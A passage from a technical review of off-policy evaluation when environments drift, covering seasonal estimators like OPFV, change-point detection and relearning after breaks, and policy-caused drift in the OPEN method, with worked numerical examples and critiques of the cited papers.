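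Another option is to control how often bounds fail over many episodes. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) does this for conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from past errors. It bounds the average failure rate over a window of recent periods, whose length follows a rule fixed in advance. When a shift occurs, the interval can fail with a probability close to one. In a window of 100 periods, that failure adds at most one percentage point to the average, but it may occur just when a new policy begins to do harm.

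## Forecasting from recurring seasons in recommendation logs

When performance varies with the seasons, last December's records may predict next December better than recent records or a trend line would. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Tatsuhiro Shimizu and colleagues at Yale, Cornell and Sony use this idea in an estimator called OPFV (Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value).

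In Shimizu and colleagues' setting, each record is an episode with a single decision. A user with features x visits at time t, the behaviour policy β picks an item a, and the shop observes a reward r. The log ends at time T, and the aim is to estimate a policy's performance at a later time τ, when both the rewards and the mix of users may have changed. They point out that no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the true value, however many records the log holds, because no record comes from time τ.

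### The estimator

OPFV needs a *time feature* z(t), a function that sorts moments into categories such as months, days of the week or holidays. The expected reward then splits into a part that depends on the category and a remainder that can vary in any way:

expected reward = g(x, z(t), a) + h(x, t, a)

This split is not an assumption, because h can absorb whatever g leaves out. The estimate for policy π at time τ is the average, over all n records, of

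mᵢ × wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ π(a|xᵢ, τ) r̂(xᵢ, τ, a)

- **The time weight mᵢ** is 1/p if the record's category is the same as that of τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p is the share of the log in that category. If each month holds a twelfth of the records, a forecast for December gives every December record a weight of 12.
- **The importance weight wᵢ** is π(aᵢ|xᵢ, τ) / β(aᵢ|xᵢ, tᵢ), the usual correction for the difference between the two policies.
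- **The reward model r̂** predicts the reward for any user, time and item. The last term averages its predictions for time τ, and the first term corrects them with the errors it made in matching records.

Without the time weight, this is close to the doubly robust estimator that Liu and colleagues built on, except that it makes its predictions for a future time.

### Last December and next December

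Suppose a shop's log covers one calendar year, with 100 records in each month. The evaluated policy collected the log, so every importance weight is 1. Its expected reward was 10 in each month from January to November and 16 in December. Christmas shopping added 5 in December, and a craze for one toy added 1. Christmas will return next year but the craze won't, so the true expected reward for next December is 15.

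The average of the whole log is 10.5. With months as the time feature and no reward model, OPFV gives 16, so it recovers the Christmas effect but wrongly forecasts that the craze will recur. The next table adds reward models.

| Model's prediction for last December | Model's prediction for next December | OPFV estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 13 + (16 − 13) = 16 |
| 14 | 13 | 13 + (16 − 14) = 15 |
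| 13 | 14 | 14 + (16 − 13) = 17 |

The second model's prediction for each December is 2 too low, yet the estimate is exactly right because the model predicts the drop of 1 between them. The third model expects the craze to grow and makes the estimate worse. In general, the bias is the average over matching records of

(true reward at t − true reward at τ) − (predicted reward at t − predicted reward at τ)

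The bias is therefore zero under the following conditions:

1. The behaviour policy sometimes chose every item that the evaluated policy might choose at time τ.
2. The log contains records from the same category as τ. A log from January to June can't support a forecast for December based on months.
3. For each user and item, the model correctly predicts how the reward changes between matching times. It may get the level wrong.
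4. The mix of users stays the same.

The published bias theorem lists only the first two as its conditions, but its proof also uses the fourth.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can accurately estimate the remainder h at the target time without data from that time or strong assumptions. A poor choice of model can also undo the seasonal matching. Suppose the model receives time only as a date, fits last year perfectly and repeats its latest prediction for any date after the log ends. It then predicts December's value of 16 for next July. Because the model made no errors last July, that month's data provide no correction, and the estimate is 16 instead of 10. The model therefore needs the season as an input. In an appendix, Shimizu and colleagues describe a version with separate parts for the time feature and the remainder.

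### When the users change too

The last term of the formula averages predictions over users from the whole year, which is wrong if different people visit in December. Suppose regular customers yield a reward of 10 and gift buyers 20, and gift buyers make up half of the visitors in December and none in other months. The true average reward for December is 15. Even with a perfect reward model, the estimate is 10.4, because only one visitor in 24 over the year is a gift buyer.

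An extended version of OPFV also applies a time weight to the predictions, so in this example it averages them over December's visitors and gives 15. It can use one time feature for the mix of users and another for the rewards, in which case the correction term uses only records that match on both. The fourth condition is then weaker, requiring only that any part of the user mix that the feature doesn't explain be the same at all matching times. A steady shift towards younger customers would violate it.

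### Choosing a time feature

A coarse time feature groups unlike moments together, and a very fine one leaves few matching records. The table compares four choices of time feature for forecasting a day next December in the shop example. It assumes that no reward model is used, and its variance includes only random variation in individual rewards, with a standard deviation of 5.

| Time feature | Matching records | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
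|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 171 | −4.5 | 0.15 | 20.4 |
| Quarter | 300 | −3 | 0.08 | 9.1 |
| Month | 100 | +1 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Exact date | About 3 | +1 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

Days of the week are the wrong feature here because they carry no information about Christmas. Exact dates add noise without reducing the bias, because the craze affected every date in December.

Random variation in the number of matching records adds noise to the estimate. If 110 records fall in December instead of the expected 100, the estimate without a reward model rises by 10%. In the example, when visits arrive at random, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5. With a reward model whose predictions are off by 1, the standard deviation is only about 0.1, so a rough model is useful even if it can't predict change.

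Shimizu and colleagues use the data to choose a feature from a list of candidates, picking the one with the smallest sum of estimated squared bias and estimated variance. They estimate a candidate's bias as the difference between its forecast and the forecast from the finest feature on the list.

This rule can't detect a bias that all the candidates share, such as the one caused by the craze. It also treats some of the noise in the finest feature's forecast as bias. If month and exact date were the only candidates in the example, and the noise were normal with known variance, the rule would pick the exact date about 32% of the time, even though the exact date's mean squared error is about seven times the month's. Leaving extremely fine features off the list reduces this problem.

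### Simulated seasons

In the main simulation, Shimizu and colleagues used a log from one year to forecast the next. They divided each year into eight seasons, and the policies chose among ten items for users described by ten features. A parameter λ set how much of the expected reward depended on the season. In most tests, λ was 0.5 and the log had 1,000 records. They compared their method with Prognosticator and two methods that assume a fixed environment: ordinary importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator.

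OPFV followed the true performance through all eight seasons of the second year, while Prognosticator was far off in the first two. OPFV also had the lowest mean squared error at every log size from 500 to 4,000 records. Its bias fell as the number of categories rose to the true eight, and its variance increased slightly with finer categories. Choosing the feature from the data, among candidates with two to 16 seasons, worked almost as well as knowing it. When λ was 0.2 or less, all the methods performed similarly.

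These simulations favour OPFV more than their description suggests. Expected rewards vary within a season only through a day-of-the-week effect, which also repeats in the second year, though Shimizu and colleagues cite this variation to show that the environment is not merely seasonal. The rewards include no short-lived fads or lasting trends, so the simulations don't test what happens when matching moments in two years differ for a reason that won't recur.

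Another simulation, in which the users change, does include such a trend. Part of the user mix followed the seasons, and the rest shifted steadily in one direction over the two years. The extended OPFV was the most accurate method in this simulation. When the seasons explained little of either the users or the rewards, it did about as well as the others.

### Learning a policy from video logs

OPFV-PG, the learning version of OPFV, searches for a new policy by following the gradient of the OPFV estimate, much as Prognosticator follows the gradient of its forecast. If a choice was rewarding last December, the search makes that choice more likely next December. Records from other months affect the search only through the reward model.

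Shimizu and colleagues tested it on KuaiRec, a set of recommendation logs from the video app Kuaishou. The reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length. They trained policies on data from 5 July to 4 August 2020 and evaluated them on data from 5 August to 5 September, with 100 videos drawn at random from 3,327. Rewards tended to be high on Sundays and low on Mondays in both periods. One version of OPFV-PG used the day of the week as its time feature, and the other chose its feature from eleven candidates, including hours and combinations of days and hours.

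| Method | Average reward over ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only, no drift assumed | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Importance sampling gradient | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust gradient | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| OPFV-PG, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| OPFV-PG, chosen feature | 1.67 | 0.63 |

Ten runs are too few to support Shimizu and colleagues' description of the OPFV-PG results as consistently much higher than those of existing methods. The better version of OPFV-PG leads the simple reward model by 0.19, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.22 if the runs were independent. Its lead over Prognosticator is 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.27.

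The rewards are also estimates, since nobody ran the learned policies on the app. Each figure is the average of three off-policy estimates computed from the later logs. The two OPFV-PG versions scored highest under all three estimators, but the estimators used the same test data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. The data covered only two months, so the experiment could test weekly patterns but not yearly ones.

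A policy search can exploit errors in the estimate, as it can with Prognosticator. An appendix proposes a penalty to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. The printed formula adds a measure of the distance between the two policies to the quantity being maximised, so a positive setting would push them apart, and the term should be subtracted instead.

### The comparison with Prognosticator

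Shimizu and colleagues classify Prognosticator as suitable for abrupt change but not for smooth change. However, Chandak and colleagues limited it to environments where every policy's performance changes smoothly. The confusion may arise because Prognosticator lets the environment change only between episodes.

In the simulation, each season had its own randomly drawn effects, so performance jumped from one season to the next. These jumps violate Prognosticator's assumption and suit OPFV's categories. Shimizu and colleagues also gave Prognosticator only eight estimates, one per season, whereas its designers fitted the curve to one estimate per episode.

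The choice of period put Prognosticator at a further disadvantage. Its Fourier features should repeat every eight blocks, one for each season. The formula printed for the learning experiments instead sets the period to 8 + δ, where δ is the number of blocks ahead, so the period ranges from 9 to 16. For the last season of the second year, the period is 16. Block 16 then has the same features as block 0, just before the log began, but it should match block 8, the same season a year earlier.

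In a fairer comparison in an appendix, Shimizu and colleagues replaced Prognosticator's waves with season indicators, so that its forecast came from the matching season. This removed about half of the gap in mean squared error between Prognosticator and OPFV, and lowered Prognosticator's bias to OPFV's level. Its variance stayed high, which they attribute to the small number of records in each block. But OPFV's correction term also uses only one season's records, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from OPFV's reward model, which learns from all the records.

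The experiments also leave out conditions in which Prognosticator should do better. Suppose performance rises by 0.5 every month for a year, with no seasonal pattern. A straight line forecasts the following January exactly, while a plain average is 3.25 too low. OPFV with months as its feature and no reward model uses last January's records, so its forecast is 6 too low. This contradicts Shimizu and colleagues' conclusion that OPFV at worst matches existing methods, which they say leaves no reason to rely on those methods under drift. A good reward model could remove the error, but it would have to forecast the trend itself.

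### What a safety test would need

Shimizu and colleagues derive the bias and variance of OPFV, but they do not give a confidence interval, compare against a baseline policy, or bound the probability of choosing a policy worse than the baseline. OPFV-PG returns whatever policy its search finds.

Random error is the easier part to add. One could choose the candidate policy, the time feature and the reward model on a training set, then compute the OPFV difference between the candidate and the baseline for each record in a test set. If the records are independent, so are these differences, and the standard error of their average can be calculated in the usual way. Suppose the estimated difference for next December is 2 in the candidate's favor, with a standard error of 0.5. A one-sided 95% lower bound is then 2 − 1.645 × 0.5, or about 1.2.

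As with a sliding window, the bound also needs a bias term to cover any change in the lead between last December and next December that the model fails to predict. If that change is at most 1, the bound falls to about 0.2 and the candidate still passes, but if it could be 1.5, the candidate fails. Records from one December can't show which limit is right.

With data from several cycles, one could estimate how much matching periods vary. For weekly patterns, SPIN's method could provide the interval. With one episode per day, indicators for the seven days of the week can describe the same patterns as a constant and three pairs of sine and cosine waves that repeat every seven days. These are Fourier features, so the wild bootstrap theorem applies if its other conditions hold. Yearly patterns are harder because a year of data contains about 52 Sundays, but three years contain only three Decembers.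 If the bootstrap gave each December one random sign, there would be only eight sign patterns, too few for a 95% bound.

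## Sudden changes: detecting a break and relearning after it

Past cycles can help predict a jump that follows the calendar, but not one that occurs because a sensor fails, a competitor cuts its prices or a patient starts a new medicine. After a break like these, a forecast from the whole record mixes data from two different environments.

### How a jump misleads a trend line

Suppose a policy's performance is 10 for 80 episodes and then 5 for the next 20, and that the estimates contain no noise. A straight line fitted to all 100 episodes gives a forecast of 6.58 for episode 101. Its robust standard error is 0.39, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 5.8 to 7.3. The true performance, 5, is well below this interval.

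The interval is wrong because the standard error measures only how much the forecast would vary if the deviations from the line were random. The wild bootstrap relies on the same assumption, since every pseudo-series is a straight line plus scatter. The forecast is off by 1.58 because a straight line can't fit a sudden drop, and resampling can't reveal that error. With a longer record of the same shape, 800 episodes at 10 followed by 200 at 5, the interval becomes more misleading because it narrows to between 6.4 and 6.8.

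In a safety test, the lower bound of 5.8 would let this policy replace a baseline that performs steadily at 5.5. The size and direction of the error depend on how long ago the fall happened:

| Episodes since the fall | Forecast for the next episode (true value 5) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 3.3 |

After about 40 episodes the forecast is right by coincidence. It then becomes too low, because the line extends a fall that has already ended. If the baseline's performance fell from 10 to 5 and 150 episodes have passed since, the upper bound on its forecast is about 3.6. A candidate that performs steadily at 4.5 then passes the test, although it is worse than the baseline.

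### Detecting a change with a cumulative sum

*Change-point detection* looks for the episode at which a series began to behave differently. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a classical method, the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), in 1954. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists CUSUM among the foundational methods for quick detection.

To detect a fall from a known mean μ, the test updates one number after each episode:

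Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + μ − Xᵢ − a)

Here Xᵢ is the latest return or performance estimate, and C₀ is zero. The allowance a is usually half the fall the test is meant to detect. While performance stays at μ, the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. After a large enough fall, the sum tends to grow, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose μ is 10, a is 2.5 and h is 8, and the returns are 10, 11, 9, 6, 4, 5 and 5. The sum stays at 0 for three episodes and then rises to 1.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. The alarm comes at the seventh episode, the fourth since the returns fell.

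Real returns are noisier. If their standard deviation is 10, how many episodes does it take to notice a fall of 5? The average of n returns has a standard deviation of 10/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% error rate detects the fall with 90% probability if

5 = (1.645 + 1.282) × 10/√n

which gives an n of about 35. A fall half as large, or noise twice as large, would take four times as many episodes. Comparing 35 new episodes with 35 old ones wouldn't be enough either. If the old mean also has to come from an equally short record, each side needs about 69 episodes.

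The figure of 35 is for a single test that starts exactly when the fall does. A monitor has to check after every episode, and noise can cause a false alarm at any of these checks. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real alarms. The next table gives approximate values for the CUSUM in the same illustration, with an allowance of 2.5.

| Threshold h | Average episodes before a false alarm | Average delay after a fall of 5 |
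|---|---|---|
| 44 | 100 | 15 |
| 86 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 131 | 10,000 | 49 |

Because of importance sampling, performance estimates for a policy that isn't running are much noisier than the observed returns, so breaks in that policy's performance usually take longer to detect.

### Learning a policy for each condition

When a log contains several breaks, one option is to divide it at the breaks and learn from each part separately. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021) do this in *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* for problems with one decision per episode (a "round"). They assume that the environment is in one of a few hidden states, such as whether a search user wants news or shopping. The state can jump at unknown times, but the system's actions don't influence it.

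Their detector compares the average logged reward in the w rounds before each moment with the average in the w rounds after it:

1. Mark every moment at which the two averages differ by at least a threshold c.
2. Declare the moment with the largest difference a change point.
3. Remove all marked moments within 2w rounds of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no marked moments remain.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Hong and colleagues prove that with high probability this procedure finds every change to within w rounds and raises no false alarms. The proof requires that every change shift the behaviour policy's average reward by at least some amount Δ, that the segments between changes last more than 4w rounds, and that the window w be long enough. For example, with 100,000 rounds, a Δ of 0.2 and a 2.5% chance of error, their formula gives a window of about 3,600 rounds, so each segment must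 last more than 14,400.

The detector uses only rewards earned under the behaviour policy, so it can miss a change that matters to the candidate policy. In the two-dose example, dose A earns 10 and dose B earns 5. If the rewards swap, the average reward for a candidate that picks A 80% of the time falls from 9 to 6, but a behaviour policy that picks each dose half the time still averages 7.5.

Hong and colleagues' other way of dividing the log uses a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates the rewards in each hidden state and the probabilities of moving between states, then assigns each round to its most probable state. If an earlier state returns, the model can assign the new rounds to that state and pool the data from both periods. They have no error bound for this method, but it worked better in their experiments.

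After dividing the log, the method uses importance sampling to learn one policy per state. The state is hidden during deployment, so an online algorithm switches between the learned policies. In the version with a guarantee, each policy has a weight, and the algorithm picks actions from the weighted mixture. When an action yields a low reward, the policies that favoured it lose weight. A small minimum weight keeps every policy available in case its state returns.

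The guarantee bounds the gap between the learned policies and the best possible set of policies, with one policy per state. One part of the bound covers rounds assigned to the wrong state, and the other covers random variation. In an illustrative case with five segments, importance weights of at most 2 and Δ = 0.2, the bound on the average loss per round is about 0.76 for a log of 100,000 rounds and 0.013 for ten million. Since rewards can't exceed 1, the bound is nearly useless for the shorter log. Online switching adds more loss, but the amount per round shrinks as deployment gets longer.

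These figures also assume that deployment goes through the same sequence of states as the log. Hong and colleagues bound the extra loss when the sequence differs, but only for states in the log. After a break into a new state, the algorithm can only choose among policies it learned for other conditions.

The simulation used to test the method had five actions and five states, and the state changed every 10,000 rounds. The best of three methods that learn a single policy averaged a reward of 0.550, compared with 0.601 for the change-point version and 0.621 for the hidden Markov version. With the detector's window of 4,000 rounds, its theorem requires segments of more than 16,000 rounds, so the theorem does not apply to this simulation.

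The other test used six days of clicks on Yahoo! news articles. Hong and colleagues built a simulator from click rates in half-day windows and ran the learned policies on the same six days and on the following four.

| Method | Relative click rate, same 6 days | Relative click rate, next 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Best single policy | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Change-point version | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Hidden Markov version | 1.25 | 1.24 |

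The gain persisted on days outside the log, although click rates probably changed smoothly on those days. The single policies stayed fixed during deployment while the new methods adapted to incoming clicks, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the log from the benefit of adapting online. It also measures average reward, and the method has no baseline to return to when every learned policy does badly.

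### Testing whether the best decisions have changed

When an episode involves several decisions, a break can affect an action's consequences many steps later. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests for changes in the *optimal Q-function*, Q(a, s), which is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and then making the best possible decisions. A revised version appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025.

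They chose this function because it determines the best policy, so the best policy can't change unless the function does. Testing the full transition probabilities would be difficult when the state has many components, and testing every possible policy would be impractical.

The data come from many people observed at the same points in time. For each possible change point u between T₀ and T, the test estimates the Q-function once from the data before u and once from the data after it. The simplest version of the test statistic is the largest value, over all u, of

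√[(u − T₀)(T − u)/(T − T₀)²] × the average of |Q before u − Q after u|

The average is over the recorded states and actions. The square root is 0.5 for a split in the middle of the record and 0.3 for a split with only a tenth of the data on one side, so it gives less weight to splits with a poor estimate on one side. The test also excludes splits very close to either end.

Even without a change, the two estimates differ by chance. To find out by how much, Li and colleagues repeatedly multiply each observation's prediction error by a fresh random number from a normal distribution and recompute the statistic. The method resembles the wild bootstrap in SPIN's safety test, but here it simulates a record without a break. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one.

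To find the latest break, the method tests a short stretch at the end of the record for stationarity, then lengthens it step by step. When the test first rejects stationarity, the method learns a new policy from the longest stretch that passed. If the test never rejects, it uses all the data. Each stretch is tested separately at the 5% level, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the search can exceed 5%.

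The method detected breaks well in simulations. In one with 100 time points and a change at the 50th, the tests kept to their 5% error rate and detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. In another, with 100 people, 50 time points and a change at the 25th, the estimates of the change point clustered around the 30th. The first states after the break still reflected the old conditions, so the method typically discarded five more time points than necessary.

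Li and colleagues also tested repeated relearning, in a setting where the effect of the actions reversed about every 50 time points. Data arrived in batches of 25 time points, and the method checked for a new break after each batch. When the actions had strong effects, it did much better than learning from the whole record and about as well as a method that was given the true change points.

### Step counts of medical interns

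The health data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training for 26 weeks. Each week, a phone app sent each intern activity suggestions with probability 1/4. The reward was the average daily step count, and the state included recent steps, sleep and mood. People may get used to the messages or tire of them, so a policy that works early in the year can stop working.

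Li and colleagues learned policies from the first 22 weeks of data and used the last four to estimate how well those policies would perform. The table gives the results from the 2022 version of the paper, in steps per day, with a weekly discount factor of 0.9.

| Specialty (interns) | Data since the latest detected break | All data | Break chosen at random | Original random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
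| Emergency (141) | 8,237 | 8,108 | 8,115 | 7,824 |
| Pediatrics (211) | 7,883 | 7,925 | 7,808 | 7,731 |
| Family practice (125) | 8,063 | 8,063 | 7,984 | 7,968 |

In emergency medicine, learning only from data after the detected break added about 130 steps a day, or 1.6%, compared with learning from all the data. In pediatrics, it led to about 40 fewer steps a day. Li and colleagues think that pediatrics had two breaks and that conditions after the second resembled those before the first. The method kept only the last few weeks of data, so it discarded older data that was still useful. A hidden Markov model like Hong and colleagues' might have pooled the data from those two similar periods.

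The test found no break in family practice, so both approaches used the same data. This doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially in the smallest of the three groups. Nobody ran the learned policies, so all the values are estimates, and they come without standard errors. The differences between specialties are therefore more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measure of its size.

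The method also assumes that everyone in a group changes at the same time, so Li and colleagues separated the specialties. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes this assumption by sorting people into clusters and estimating the most recent change point for each cluster.

A policy's performance can change even when the optimal Q-function doesn't. Suppose a dose begins to lead to state X instead of state Y. If the best treatment works equally well in both states, the optimal Q-function stays the same. But if the baseline policy handles X badly, its performance falls, and a test that checks only the optimal Q-function won't detect the drop. A safety monitor therefore needs to track the performance of the two policies it compares.

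### Restarting after an alarm

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds a wrapper with a change detector to algorithms designed for fixed environments. The algorithm learns as usual until the detector raises an alarm. The wrapper then deletes everything the algorithm has learned, along with the detector's records, and starts again.

To detect when an abandoned action has improved, DARLING occasionally runs *probing episodes*, in which it picks every action uniformly at random. It uses these episodes only for detection. For each combination of state, action and step, it checks whether the average reward or the probability of any next state has shifted.

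Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the wrapper's dynamic regret grows at nearly the slowest possible rate. The proof requires the random policy to reach every state often enough and the breaks to be far enough apart to detect. They also report an error in the proof for MASTER, an earlier method that needs no advance knowledge of the changes. They calculate that MASTER's detector could not trigger within 10¹⁹ episodes in the type of problem they studied.

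In ten simulated environments, each with 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more total reward than the other methods, but it is less clear how much detection contributed. For example, in a problem with 10 states, four actions and ten steps, the paper's formula schedules one probing episode in about 2,600. Over 50,000 episodes, that gives 20 probing episodes, or 200 recorded steps for 400 combinations of state, action and step. This is far too little data to find a break, so any advantage in a problem of that size would come almost entirely from the underlying algorithm.

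More frequent probing would find breaks sooner, but a hospital can't give patients random insulin doses for a day to check whether their bodies have changed. It would have to probe with small variations around an acceptable dose, which provide less information about very different policies.

### Joining detection to a safety test

There does not yet seem to be a published method that combines change detection with a high-confidence test against a baseline. The two parts exist separately. *SNPL* (2025), for example, computes lower bounds on several measures of a candidate's improvement and returns the baseline if no candidate passes, but its test works on a fixed set of past data. One could combine the parts as follows:

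1. While a candidate runs, monitor its returns and the estimated difference between its performance and the baseline's.
2. After an alarm, return to the baseline, with enough variation in its actions to evaluate other policies.
3. Estimate when the break happened, and remove earlier episodes from the safety test.
4. Collect new data until the test has a reasonable chance of recognising a real improvement.
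5. Search for a candidate and test it on new episodes that played no part in the search or in locating the break.

Step 5 keeps the procedure from choosing a starting point just before a run of good luck, which can happen when the same data determine both where the new segment begins and whether the candidate passes. Placing the break too early is also risky, because the test set then includes episodes from before the change. Suppose a candidate led the baseline by 3 before the break and trails it by 1 afterwards. A test set with 10 old and 30 new episodes would show an average lead of zero, even though the candidate is now worse.

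Step 4 can take much longer than detection. If the candidate's true lead is 2 and the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 10 per episode, a 5% test needs about 215 new episodes to accept the candidate with 90% probability. If each episode has a 1% chance of a break, only about 12% of these waits would finish without another break, so the baseline would run most of the time.

Old data can shorten the wait if they are used only to predict rewards, as in regression-assisted estimation. If this halved the standard deviation, the test would need about 54 new episodes. Discounting old data instead would leave the estimate partly biased by data from before the break.

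A false alarm causes the same wait. If one occurs after every 1,000 episodes on average and each requires 215 episodes of retesting, the baseline runs unnecessarily about 18% of the time.

### When the baseline is no longer safe

Returning to the baseline always satisfies the formal safety condition, but a break may have made the baseline harmful. In the earlier insulin example, if each unit suddenly lowered blood glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 30, the doctor's two units would bring the reading down to a dangerously low 48.

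The candidate may handle the new conditions better than the baseline, and then the alarm triggers a switch to a worse policy. A system that relies on a baseline therefore also needs a limit on harm that doesn't depend on the baseline's performance, and another fallback for when the baseline exceeds that limit. In medicine, the fallback could be calling the doctor for a new prescription.

### Breaks that no data can show

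A detector can't find a break that happens after the last observation. Suppose breaks occur with probability 1% per episode and a new policy runs for eight episodes before the next test. The chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. If the safety test has a 5% failure rate without breaks, the true failure rate could be as high as 12.7%, even if the detector found every past break. The increase is smaller if some breaks leave the new policy better than the baseline.

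Recent breaks add to the risk. There is a 27% chance that a jump occurred within the last 31 episodes, and the detector that takes 31 episodes on average to notice a fall may well not have noticed it yet.

Shorter deployments reduce the risk per decision. With two episodes instead of eight, jumps add at most 2.0 percentage points. But the system then makes four times as many decisions, so total exposure over a year stays the same unless each new observation helps detect a break sooner.

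The rate of jumps is hard to learn from a short record. Even if 100 episodes contain no jumps, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3% per episode. At that rate, an eight-episode deployment has a 21% chance of including a jump. To justify a lower figure, the user needs other evidence, such as records from similar patients or the known failure rate of a machine part.

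## When the deployed policy changes the environment

A system's own actions can also cause drift. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), Chandak, Shankar and colleagues give the example of a robot that does a task once a day and earns a reward of 8 for walking or 10 for running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers all later returns from both walking and running by a small fraction. They call this drift *active*. Drift only from outside causes, such as corrosion, is *passive*, and *hybrid* drift combines the two.

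The table shows an illustration in which each run cuts all later returns by 1%.

| Days of running so far | Return from running next | Return from walking next | Return from walking if the robot had never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 7.86 | 6.29 | 8 |
| 48 | 6.17 | 4.94 | 8 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 2.93 | 8 |

On any given day, running earns more than walking, whatever the condition of the motors. But over n days, a robot that always runs earns 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), while one that always walks earns 8n. The runner's total is higher through day 47, when it has 376.5 and the walker has 376. The walker leads from day 48, and after 100 days it has 800 and the runner has 634.

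### Why every safety test can pass

SPIN excludes policy-caused drift and compares the candidate and the baseline in the same future episode. Suppose walking is the baseline and running is the candidate. Running earns 10 to walking's 8 on a new robot, and 3.66 to walking's 2.93 after 100 runs, so each acceptance of running satisfies the formal safety condition. The returns of both policies fall by 63% over those runs, but the condition doesn't compare them with the 8 that walking would still earn on an undamaged robot. Going back to the baseline wouldn't help much, since the robot would then walk with worn motors.

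It would be better to forecast each policy in the environment it would create, but a short forecast can still mislead. Over eight days, the longest period in the SPIN experiments, running earns 77.3 on a new robot and walking earns 64, so running passes this test too. But those eight days of running also lower the robot's later returns by 7.7%. If the robot walks from then on, the loss cancels the gain of 13.3 within 22 days. A test therefore has to cover a longer period or put a value on the robot's condition at the end.

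### A fixed rule of change

Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains), estimates the total return a policy would earn if it ran for the next L episodes. Let Jᵢ be the evaluated policy's true performance in the environment of episode i. The environment of episode i + 1 may depend on that environment and on everything that happened during episode i.

OPEN doesn't assume that performance follows a known function of time. Instead, it assumes that performance changes according to a fixed rule. For any policy π′ that might run in episode i,

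Pr( Jᵢ₊₁ | the environment of episode i, π′ runs ) = Pr( Jᵢ₊₁ | Jᵢ, π′ runs )

The policy π′ can differ from the policy being evaluated. In the robot example, we can ask how running today will change the return from walking.

The assumption has two parts. The rule must stay the same over time, and the evaluated policy's current performance must contain all the information about the environment that matters for its next performance. Chandak and colleagues call the first part *higher-order stationarity*, because returns may change, but only in a fixed way. A fixed environment is a special case, as is passive drift, where the choice of π′ makes no difference.

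### Correcting the data twice

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how the evaluated policy would have performed in each past episode, using importance sampling.
2. Correct each estimate again, for how the environment would have changed if the evaluated policy had run in the episode before.
3. Use regression to learn how one episode's performance predicts the next.
4. Apply the fitted rule repeatedly to forecast the next L episodes, and add up the forecasts.

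Suppose the evaluated policy runs 80% of the time and the behaviour policy ran 50% of the time. On a new robot, the evaluated policy's performance is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. As in the two-dose example, the weights are 1.6 for a run and 0.4 for a walk, so the estimates are 16 and 3.2, which average 9.6.

These weights don't correct for wear. After a run, the policy's performance the next day is 9.504, and after a walk it is still 9.6. Under the behaviour policy, the average is 9.552, a fall of 0.5%. The evaluated policy runs more often, so it would wear the robot faster. Multiplying each next-day value by the weight of the *previous* day's action gives

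0.5 × 1.6 × 9.504 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 9.6 = 9.523

which is a fall of 0.8%, the correct rate. The difference between 0.5% and 0.8% looks small, but it compounds. After 200 episodes, the rate of 0.5% would leave 37% of the original performance, while the rate of 0.8% would leave 20%.

Let Wᵢ be the product of the importance ratios in episode i and Ĵᵢ the estimate of Jᵢ. Chandak and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the average of WᵢĴᵢ₊₁ equals the expected performance in episode i + 1 if the evaluated policy had run in episode i. In the proof, the policy acts in episode i, the environment changes, and the policy acts in episode i + 1. Once the actions and their results are known, the change no longer depends on which policy chose those actions, so only the two sets of actions need reweighting. If the change depended directly on several earlier episodes, each of them would need its own weight.

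Chandak and colleagues point out two cases in which the method becomes simpler. If the evaluated policy collected all the data, every weight is 1, so no correction is needed. If the drift is known to be passive, the correction for the environment would only add noise.

### Why ordinary regression fails

The simplest rule is Jᵢ₊₁ = θJᵢ plus random noise, where θ is 0.992 in the example. Nobody can observe Jᵢ, so a regression has to use the noisy estimate Ĵᵢ as input.

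Noise in the value to be predicted mostly averages out, but noise in the input doesn't. In the example, the input jumps between 16 and 3.2 although the true performance is 9.6 each time. The next performance hardly moves in response, so the regression concludes that performance has little effect on what follows, and it estimates a slope too close to zero. Chandak and colleagues show that with unlimited data the estimate approaches

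θ × (average of Jᵢ²) / (average of Jᵢ² + average noise variance)

Here the squared performance is 92.2 and the noise variance is 41.0, which gives 0.69 instead of 0.992.

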